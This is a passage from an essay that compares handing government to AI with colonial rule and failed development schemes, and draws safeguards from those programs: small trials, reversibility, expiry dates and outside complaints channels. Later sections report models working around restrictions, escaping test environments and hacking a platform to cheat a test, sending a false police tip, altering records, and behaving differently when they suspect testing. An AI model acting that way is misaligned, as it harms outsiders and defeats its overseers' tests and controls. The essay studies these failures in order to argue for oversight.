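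Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will absurd. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security." He opposed letting AI govern, but had mixed views on letting it do particular jobs by itself. His examples of such jobs, in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software.

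Not everybody believed Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's essays and from more explicit statements by other leaders of the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and is critical of every company's plans, found that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) also doubts that the old slide ever went through full corporate approval. Even if it did, one slide is weak evidence of what a chief executive believes.

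It is more useful to ask how Amodei would put democratic control into practice than what he privately believes. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, points out that nobody voted on whether to build such AI. Anthropic once had about 1,000 Americans help revise the principles it trains Claude on, but the company decided what to do with their answers. In February Amodei suggested that legislatures might one day contribute to those principles, but said he wouldn't do it yet because legislatures are so slow. In September he said that some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments might be the right direction, but would take years.

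Lovely concludes that Amodei treats democratic involvement as a nice extra. That may be unfair, because joint oversight by several governments would take years to negotiate. But the arrangement resembles the League of Nations mandates in that those who hold the power say they will share it later and also decide when to do so.

### Do the opponents have a plan?

Other leaders of AI companies have also publicly opposed handover. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) mentions warnings from Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI. On November 30, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far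 AI may exceed human ability.

Mowshowitz doesn't want a handover either, but thinks its opponents have no stable alternative. If companies build systems far more capable than people, he expects every arrangement that keeps people in charge to collapse or turn into something worse. The only alternative he considers at least as good as a handover is not building superintelligent AI.

His main example is a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. People would use AI to monitor other AI, and well-aligned systems would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them from becoming dangerous. Barak thinks this will fail on the current path. Mowshowitz adds that the proposal needs a cap on the speed of progress, which nobody knows how to set or enforce.

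Mowshowitz is right that opposing handover isn't a plan, but his own alternative, refusing to build superintelligence, works only if everyone able to build it refuses. Like Barak's, it therefore needs a limit that somebody can enforce. Altman and Brockman's promise needs one too, since it does little good if a rival builds the system instead. Handover isn't obviously stable either, because governments and companies would have strong reasons to fight over which AI governs and who trains it. The lack of a good alternative is a reason to look harder for one, and it doesn't mean people have agreed to handover.

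### Better motives than a colonial governor's

Nobody in this debate proposes conquest, so the comparison with colonial rule needs justification. An aligned AI would not draw a salary from local taxpayers, have friends with mining concessions, or feel contempt for the people it governed, all of which made colonial government bad. Not having to pay officials' salaries would alone have left taxpayers in French West Africa considerably better off.

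Better motives would not have prevented all of the harm, though. Nyerere did not want mines or plantations for himself, but his government still burned people's houses to make them move into villages.

People ruled by an AI would also need a way to know that it was benevolent. Alexander requires that "we" determine this to our own satisfaction, but only a few hundred people can run the tests, while billions would live under the AI's rule. Colonial governments were also satisfied that their own intentions were good. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish an AI's benevolence, and doing so is harder because some models behave differently when they are being tested.

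Suppose a country considers 100 AI systems for the job, of which 90 are benevolent and 10 only appear to be. A good test passes all 90 and catches 7 of the 10. Of the 93 that pass, 3 are bad, so picking one at random carries about a 3% risk of bad government. Voters might sensibly accept that risk if they could dismiss the system after five years, but if they could never dismiss it, they would be accepting the risk for all their descendants as well as themselves.

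Alignment also leaves open whose intentions the AI follows. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Most of the risk involves heads of government, such as an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI, or an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could stop it. These numbers are largely gut estimates, but the reasoning behind them is sound. A perfectly obedient system makes its controllers' motives more important, because no subordinate will soften their orders. During China's famine, some local leaders under-reported the harvest to keep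 grain for their villages, whereas an AI system aligned with Beijing would have reported the full amount.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, recalls that in the nineteenth century everyone outside Europe found out what it means to face industrialized opponents without being industrialized. He then compares an openly domineering plan for AI with the one Alexander defends, in which responsible companies build dangerous AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before reckless rivals catch up. Buterin thinks the two plans are nearly the same, because in both a small group that believes in its own goodness races to get powerful AI before anyone else.

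The plans could end very differently if the careful group kept its word. But someone in Nairobi or Jakarta cannot check which kind of group is ahead and has no say in what it does with the lead. The Africans whom Europeans ruled under a "sacred trust of civilization" were in the same position.

### Flight, evasion and revolt

Colonial subjects rarely had a vote, but they could limit or stop a bad program. They fled, as many tenants on the old Groundnut Scheme land did within a year. They evaded orders, like the Tanzanian villagers who neglected the communal fields and fed themselves from their own plots. Sometimes they revolted, as in Indochina and Algeria, where France lost expensive wars against independence.

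Rulers also depended on the people who carried out their orders. A clerk could lose a file or leak it to a newspaper, and soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd. Colonial powers ruled large territories with very few of their own officials, so they needed local police, interpreters and chiefs, who might stop cooperating.

An AI government could remove most of people's means of resisting it without meaning any harm. If it ran every country, people would have nowhere to flee. If sensors tracked every field and payment, few people could evade its orders. And if machines did the work of clerks and soldiers, a revolt could no longer succeed by winning those workers over.

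Technology might also strengthen the governed. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes two scenarios, one of total surveillance and one in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements. Villagers with such help could have read the Groundnut Scheme's rainfall figures themselves. Whether AI helps the ruler or the ruled depends mostly on who controls it. The second scenario requires citizens to have systems that the government doesn't run, which becomes less likely if all government is handed to one AI.

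The ability to resist is worth having even under a ruler who seems benevolent, although resistance can do harm. Hundreds of thousands of people died in Algeria's war of independence, and people who hid from smallpox vaccinators put their neighbours at risk. But the ability to resist protects people in the 3% case, much as insurance protects a homeowner who expects no fire. It can help even when the ruler is truly benevolent, because such a ruler can make honest mistakes and learns from the villagers who walk away.

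The most troubling possibility is that an AI persuades people not to want to resist. Persuasion can be legitimate, as when a doctor shows a worried mother a vaccine's safety record. One way to tell whether it is legitimate is to ask whether the same method would have worked just as well for a bad plan. The safety record persuades the mother only because the vaccine is safe, and she could have someone else check it. If a system knows her well enough to find the words that would make her accept anything, her agreement is no evidence that the plan is good. With only textbooks and chalk, Tanzania's school lessons seem to have made pupils somewhat more respectful of authority and less inclined to question it. A very persuasive AI government might face no flight, evasion or revolt and have excellent approval ratings, and it would look the same from outside whether it was governing well or badly.

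### Delegation is not conquest

Handing government to an AI system need not resemble colonial rule. When a parliament lets an independent central bank set interest rates, this isn't considered colonialism. If a country's voters chose an AI system to run their water supply, or even their government, and could vote it out again, they would have set the terms themselves. Ypi's objection to colonialism, that one side denied the other equal and reciprocal terms, would largely not apply.

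This seems right to me as far as it goes.

 It succeeds against the claim that every handover is colonial, but it protects only handovers that really are voluntary and that people can reverse.

Pressure can make a choice less voluntary. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon and thinks that embracing AI has been the best predictor of any organization's success in recent decades. Organizations therefore, in roon's view, give more and more of themselves to AI, whatever they set out to do. Countries could face the same pressure. Meiji Japan chose to industrialize, but it knew what had happened to countries that hadn't. If one government hands its economy and army to AI and gains a large advantage, its neighbours' parliaments may vote to follow without feeling that they have much choice.

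Another problem is that a permanent handover would bind people who did not vote for it. If 60% approved it in 2030, they would be deciding for the other 40% and for everyone born afterwards. Even Mill, who defended despotism abroad, denied in *On Liberty* that a person could validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all future use of it.

### What would keep a handover revocable

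A legal right to take power back may have little effect if the ruler refuses to leave. South Africa governed South West Africa under a League of Nations mandate. In 1966 the United Nations General Assembly declared the mandate over, but South Africa stayed. The territory became independent as Namibia only in 1990, after a long war.

An AI system could become just as hard to remove without disobeying anybody. In the dry valley where farmers compete for water, suppose the water office employs 40 people when an AI system takes over the sluices. The council keeps the right to switch it off at any time. Ten years later the office has three employees, none of whom has run the sluices by hand, and the farmers have planted crops that need more water because the system shares it out so well. The council can still vote to switch the system off, but half the harvest would die. Amodei's distinction between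 governing and doing particular jobs may therefore be hard to maintain, since a machine could come to govern the valley without anyone deciding that it should.

For the council's right to mean something, at least four things have to be true:

- Somebody else can do the job, whether trained people or a rival system.
- Farmers can learn how well the system is doing from sources it doesn't control.
- Those who vote against it don't risk losing their water.
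- The system doesn't control the police, the money or the electricity that the council would need to enforce its decision.

The council can test the first of these by running the sluices by hand for a week every year, in a season when mistakes do little harm. It could also let the system's authority lapse every few years unless the farmers renew it, so that they get a vote even if everyone is unhappy but nobody wants to speak first. If valleys hand over control one at a time, farmers can compare their valley with the next one, or move there.

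These measures make a handover safer by giving up some of what its supporters want. A Kemalist AI is meant to stop an elected leader from becoming a dictator, and a leader who can switch it off will do so first. But if nobody can switch it off, it is the kind of ruler that the colonial comparison warns about. Constitutions deal with a similar conflict by making some changes slow instead of impossible. A country could require two votes to remove its AI guardian, with an election in between, which would prevent a would-be dictator from removing it quickly but let a determined public do so within a few years. That works only if the guardian accepts the second vote. Turkey's generals intervened when they disliked the direction voters were taking, and elected governments took decades to bring them under control, even though the generals needed recruits and a budget and had to retire, limits that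 an AI might not have.

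## Safeguards drawn from failed programs, applied to AI systems

A right to take power back helps only once people notice something is wrong. Critics of planning have mostly looked for ways to notice problems sooner and limit the damage until then.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper distinguished utopian engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, from piecemeal engineering, which changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts. He wanted reformers to relieve the worst suffering rather than pursue an ideal, because people agree more easily about what hurts them. If a single reform fails, the damage is limited and somebody can repair it.

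Popper also thought that only piecemeal reformers can learn much from what they do. A government that changes where people live, what they grow and who owns the land in one year can't tell which change ruined the harvest. Popper argued that even a benevolent dictator would struggle to find out whether his measures were helping, because authoritarian rule discourages complaints.

Scott's advice at the end of *Seeing Like a State* is similar but more practical. Planners should take a small step and observe the results before planning the next one, and they should prefer changes they can undo. They should plan on surprises, for example by preparing farmland so that it could grow any of several crops. They should also assume that people will improve a design once they live with it, as Tanzanians did when they built their own houses on plots the government had surveyed.

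Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why governments in poor countries often can't carry out their own policies, turned such advice into a working method. In *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation* (2013), they criticize reforms that copy the look of a successful institution, such as a model law that nobody follows. They propose four steps instead:

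1. Start from a problem that local people want solved, not from a ready-made solution.
2. Give staff permission to try several responses, including unusual ones.
3. Check the results quickly and adjust while the work is still going on.
4. Involve the many people who will have to make the change work.

Most of the evidence for this method comes from case studies, so it is weaker than the evidence for Indonesia's schools, for example. The method also needs superiors who tolerate failed attempts, and the governments that most need help may not have such superiors.

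### Small trials and reversible changes

Together with the record of the programs themselves, this advice suggests five rules for an AI system with power over people's lives:

- Try every change on a small scale first.
- Keep the change reversible.
- Let people decline it.
- Hear complaints through a channel the system doesn't control.
- End the system's powers on a fixed date unless people renew them.

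The Groundnut Scheme is a useful case for judging the value of small trials, because its planners chose not to run one. A trial on a few thousand acres at Kongwa would have exposed the hard soil within a season. The lack of rain might have taken longer to show. Only about one year in five had enough rain for a groundnut crop, so if good years came at random, a one-year trial had about a 20% chance of falling in one and looking promising. A three-year trial had less than a 1% chance of getting only good years.

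But three years was a long time for a country short of cooking fat, and delay does the most harm when a program works. If the Green Revolution had come later, for example, poor countries would probably have been considerably poorer. An AI system could design a trial in minutes, but the trial would still have to wait for the next rainy season.

Whether a trial is worth the delay depends on how bad a failure could be. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 10% chance of killing 5,000 people before anyone can stop it. A one-year trial that reliably detects the bad case would prevent 500 deaths on average, but the delay would lead to 900, so it would be better to skip the trial. If the bad case would kill 20,000 people, the trial would prevent 2,000 deaths on average and be worth running. The harm is usually smaller when people can undo a mistake quickly, so reversible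 changes need less testing.

Tanzania's officials burned the homes of families they had moved to new villages so that the families could not go back. If the families had kept their old houses and fields for two harvests, many would probably have left the villages that had no water nearby, and officials would have learned which sites were bad without having to ask.

This would also have had drawbacks, since families would have had to look after two places and the government would have had to build schools without knowing how many children would stay. Some of the best changes, such as eradicating smallpox or teaching girls to read, can't be undone. Demanding stronger evidence for changes that are harder to undo therefore makes more sense than forbidding irreversible ones. It also helps to check every few years whether a change is still reversible.

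### Refusal, complaints and expiry dates

From 1893, American Indian parents had a formal right to refuse the off-reservation boarding schools. That right was hard to rely on because the government that wanted the children enrolled also handed out the food rations. An AI system that ran both the schools and the rations would put parents in the same position, even if it never threatened anyone. People can refuse an offer more safely when the body making it doesn't also control the things they can't do without.

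Letting people decline can also hurt others. A man who refuses a smallpox vaccine may infect his neighbours, and parents who keep a child out of school are deciding for the child. Individuals can't opt out of some changes, such as a dam built upstream of their farms. The nearest substitute is a vote, but people who vote against the dam still have to live with it if they lose.

Complaints need a channel outside the system because people distort reports that will be used to judge them, as Chinese officials did with harvest figures. Australia's Robodebt scheme had such a channel in the appeals tribunal, which ruled against income averaging from 2017 on, but each ruling settled only one person's case. If ten such rulings had automatically paused the scheme until a court decided whether it was legal, Robodebt might have ended about two years earlier.

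The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared irrigation systems, fisheries and forests for long periods, in some cases centuries. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists eight principles that Ostrom found such communities tend to share. Among these principles, most people affected by the rules can help to change them, the monitors are users of the resource or answer to the users, and a cheap local forum settles disputes quickly. In the dry valley where an AI system controls the sluices, the farmers would choose the inspector who reads the water gauges and could get a dispute heard before the crop dies.

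A complaints body with the power to stop a program can also block a good one. For example, a landowner who profits from the old water rules could have an AI system write a thousand objections overnight to a program that would change them. Counting only the complaints that an independent body upholds would reduce this problem, but someone would still have to read every complaint.

India's state of emergency in the 1970s shows the limits of expiry dates as a safeguard. Under the constitution at the time, an emergency that parliament had approved could continue until the government chose to end it. A 1978 amendment made emergencies lapse after six months unless parliament renews them by a two-thirds vote. This rule would probably not have stopped the sterilization campaign of 1976–77, because Indira Gandhi's party held about two thirds of the seats in the lower house and many of her opponents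 were in jail. She lost power only when voters defeated her party in a general election. An expiry date therefore protects people only if those who vote on renewal don't depend on the ruler.

Expiry dates also discourage long-term plans. A farmer may not plant an orchard if the water rules could lapse in three years, just as owners who fear another land reform seem to invest less in their land. If renewal fails by accident, a service that worked well may stop.

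### What developers tell their models

Some AI developers have published rules for how their models should behave, and parts of those rules resemble this advice. But none of the three main documents was written for a system that governs people.

Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution. The version published in January 2026 gives the highest priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Anthropic wants Claude to raise concerns or decline a task instead of taking drastic action on its own. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep its choices reversible and be especially careful before doing anything destructive. Anthropic expects to allow AI more autonomy as trust grows, but wants to avoid giving it irrevocable power over important matters now.

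OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The late 2025 version requires a model that works by itself for long periods to keep to an agreed scope, which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop and ask. Every scope also needs a time limit or another condition that ends the work unless somebody renews it. This is very close to having powers expire by default, although OpenAI wrote it for jobs that last hours or days.

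Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own MAI models in September 2026. Its guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*, 2026). According to Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026), the models may not resist correction or shutdown by authorized people, and may not expand their own goals. Any AI systems they delegate work to must keep to limits at least as strict. Users and the businesses that deploy the models can't override the code's red lines.

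Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI also ranks human control above finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). A model that can't complete a task within the rules should fail at it rather than break them. Under such a rule, the Chinese officials who searched farmers' homes to meet their grain quotas would have had to miss the quotas instead. Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft. It released the code for six weeks of public consultation and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

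The documents cover reversibility and shutdown most thoroughly, and refusal and outside complaints least. They put the developer, the business that deploys the model and the user in control. In the valley, these might be an AI company, the water office and an official, but not the farmers. Developers tell their models to avoid harming outsiders, but a farmer who gets no water can't instruct the model and, under these documents, has nobody to appeal to. Mill's complaint about rulers who answer to somebody other than the governed applies here.

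A developer could fairly reply that the law should handle this. A water law can give farmers a right of appeal regardless of the model's instructions, much as bank customers rely on courts rather than the bank's staff handbook. This works where such laws exist and courts enforce them.

Strict obedience is also harmful when the people in charge are wrong. During China's famine, some local leaders saved grain for their villages by lying about the harvest. A model couldn't do the same, because all three developers want their models to be honest with the people who oversee them. Anthropic does allow Claude to refuse openly. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power illegitimately have historically needed, and to withhold its help as a soldier or clerk might. That is better than blind obedience, but a government can respond to a refusal by switching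 to a more compliant model.

### Models that worked around their limits

Instructions are only useful if models follow them. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

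One of these actions shows how hard it can be for outsiders to complain. In July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It took two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip had been marked as spam, so nobody who received it had reason to complain to Anthropic.

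Other models besides Anthropic's have done this. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a code-sharing platform, to cheat on a cybersecurity test, Hürriyet Daily News reports. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models, had a similar incident after giving AI agents internet access for a hacking test, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October, the institute could resume most of its work.

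These incidents complicate the advice to start small. A trial of new seeds on one field can't spread to the next valley by itself, but a trial of an AI system is small only if someone outside the system keeps it from acting beyond the trial.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic filter that checks for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The filter blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of recent tests in Anthropic's sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, found no case of a model breaking out, though models had exploited staff's mistakes in setting it up.

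It is hard to say how often limits fail in ordinary use, because developers report the failures they find and not the millions of tasks that went as intended. Anthropic says it has made substantial progress against the blackmail it once saw in staged tests of its models, but the same account describes newer kinds of misbehaviour, including agents that altered records or mislabelled a transcript. An AI planner that did this would corrupt the information people need to decide whether to keep using it.

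### When a trial stops being informative

A trial of an AI system is useful only if the system would act the same way after the trial. In development programs, trial results have failed to carry over even without any deception. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) studied schools that got extra teachers on short contracts. Test scores rose when an international charity hired the teachers but not when the government did, although the contracts were identical. A trial run by the charity alone would have measured the charity's results accurately but wrongly predicted those of the national program.

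An AI system may notice that it is in a trial. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a pre-release test, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

The figure doesn't show that suspicion changed the model's behavior, but there is evidence that it sometimes does. AISI found that models sometimes act differently when someone is monitoring them. Upstox, an Indian brokerage with a news site, reports that Anthropic found a "moderate effect" in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which generally followed safety expectations more closely when it suspected scrutiny. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are in a test and may adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety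 tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

A trial can understate the harm an AI system will do if the system suspects a test more often in the trial than in everyday use. Suppose a system never does harm when it suspects a test, and does harm in 5% of cases when it doesn't. In a trial of 1,000 cases, it suspects a test in 960, so the other 40 produce about two harmful acts, a rate of 0.2%. Once it is running the valley, it suspects a test in only 10% of cases, and the rate of harm rises to 4.5%, more than twenty times the trial rate. If it still suspected a test in 96% of cases, the trial rate would have been accurate. The 96% figure would therefore be more useful alongside the equivalent figure for ordinary work.

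Testers can narrow that difference by making trials more realistic, since inconsistent data or tools can reveal to a system that it is being tested. They can also watch the system at work after the trial. Anthropic said that its tests of Opus 4.6 were still informative, partly because it had also studied the model's inner workings and its behaviour in real pilot deployments. However, watching is also getting harder. One common method is to have a second AI system review the first one's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

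Trials still protect well against honest mistakes. If an AI system had recommended groundnuts for Kongwa, a few dry seasons would have exposed the error even if the system knew it was in a trial, because it couldn't change the rainfall. Trials protect much less well against a system that behaves well only until people trust it. If such a system allocated the valley's water, the farmers would do better to treat every year as a trial, with unannounced inspections, gauges the system can't touch, and a vote on whether to continue. Even if the system shared the water fairly only because it expected inspections, the farmers would still get their share, as long as the inspections never stopped and the system never gained enough power to ignore them.
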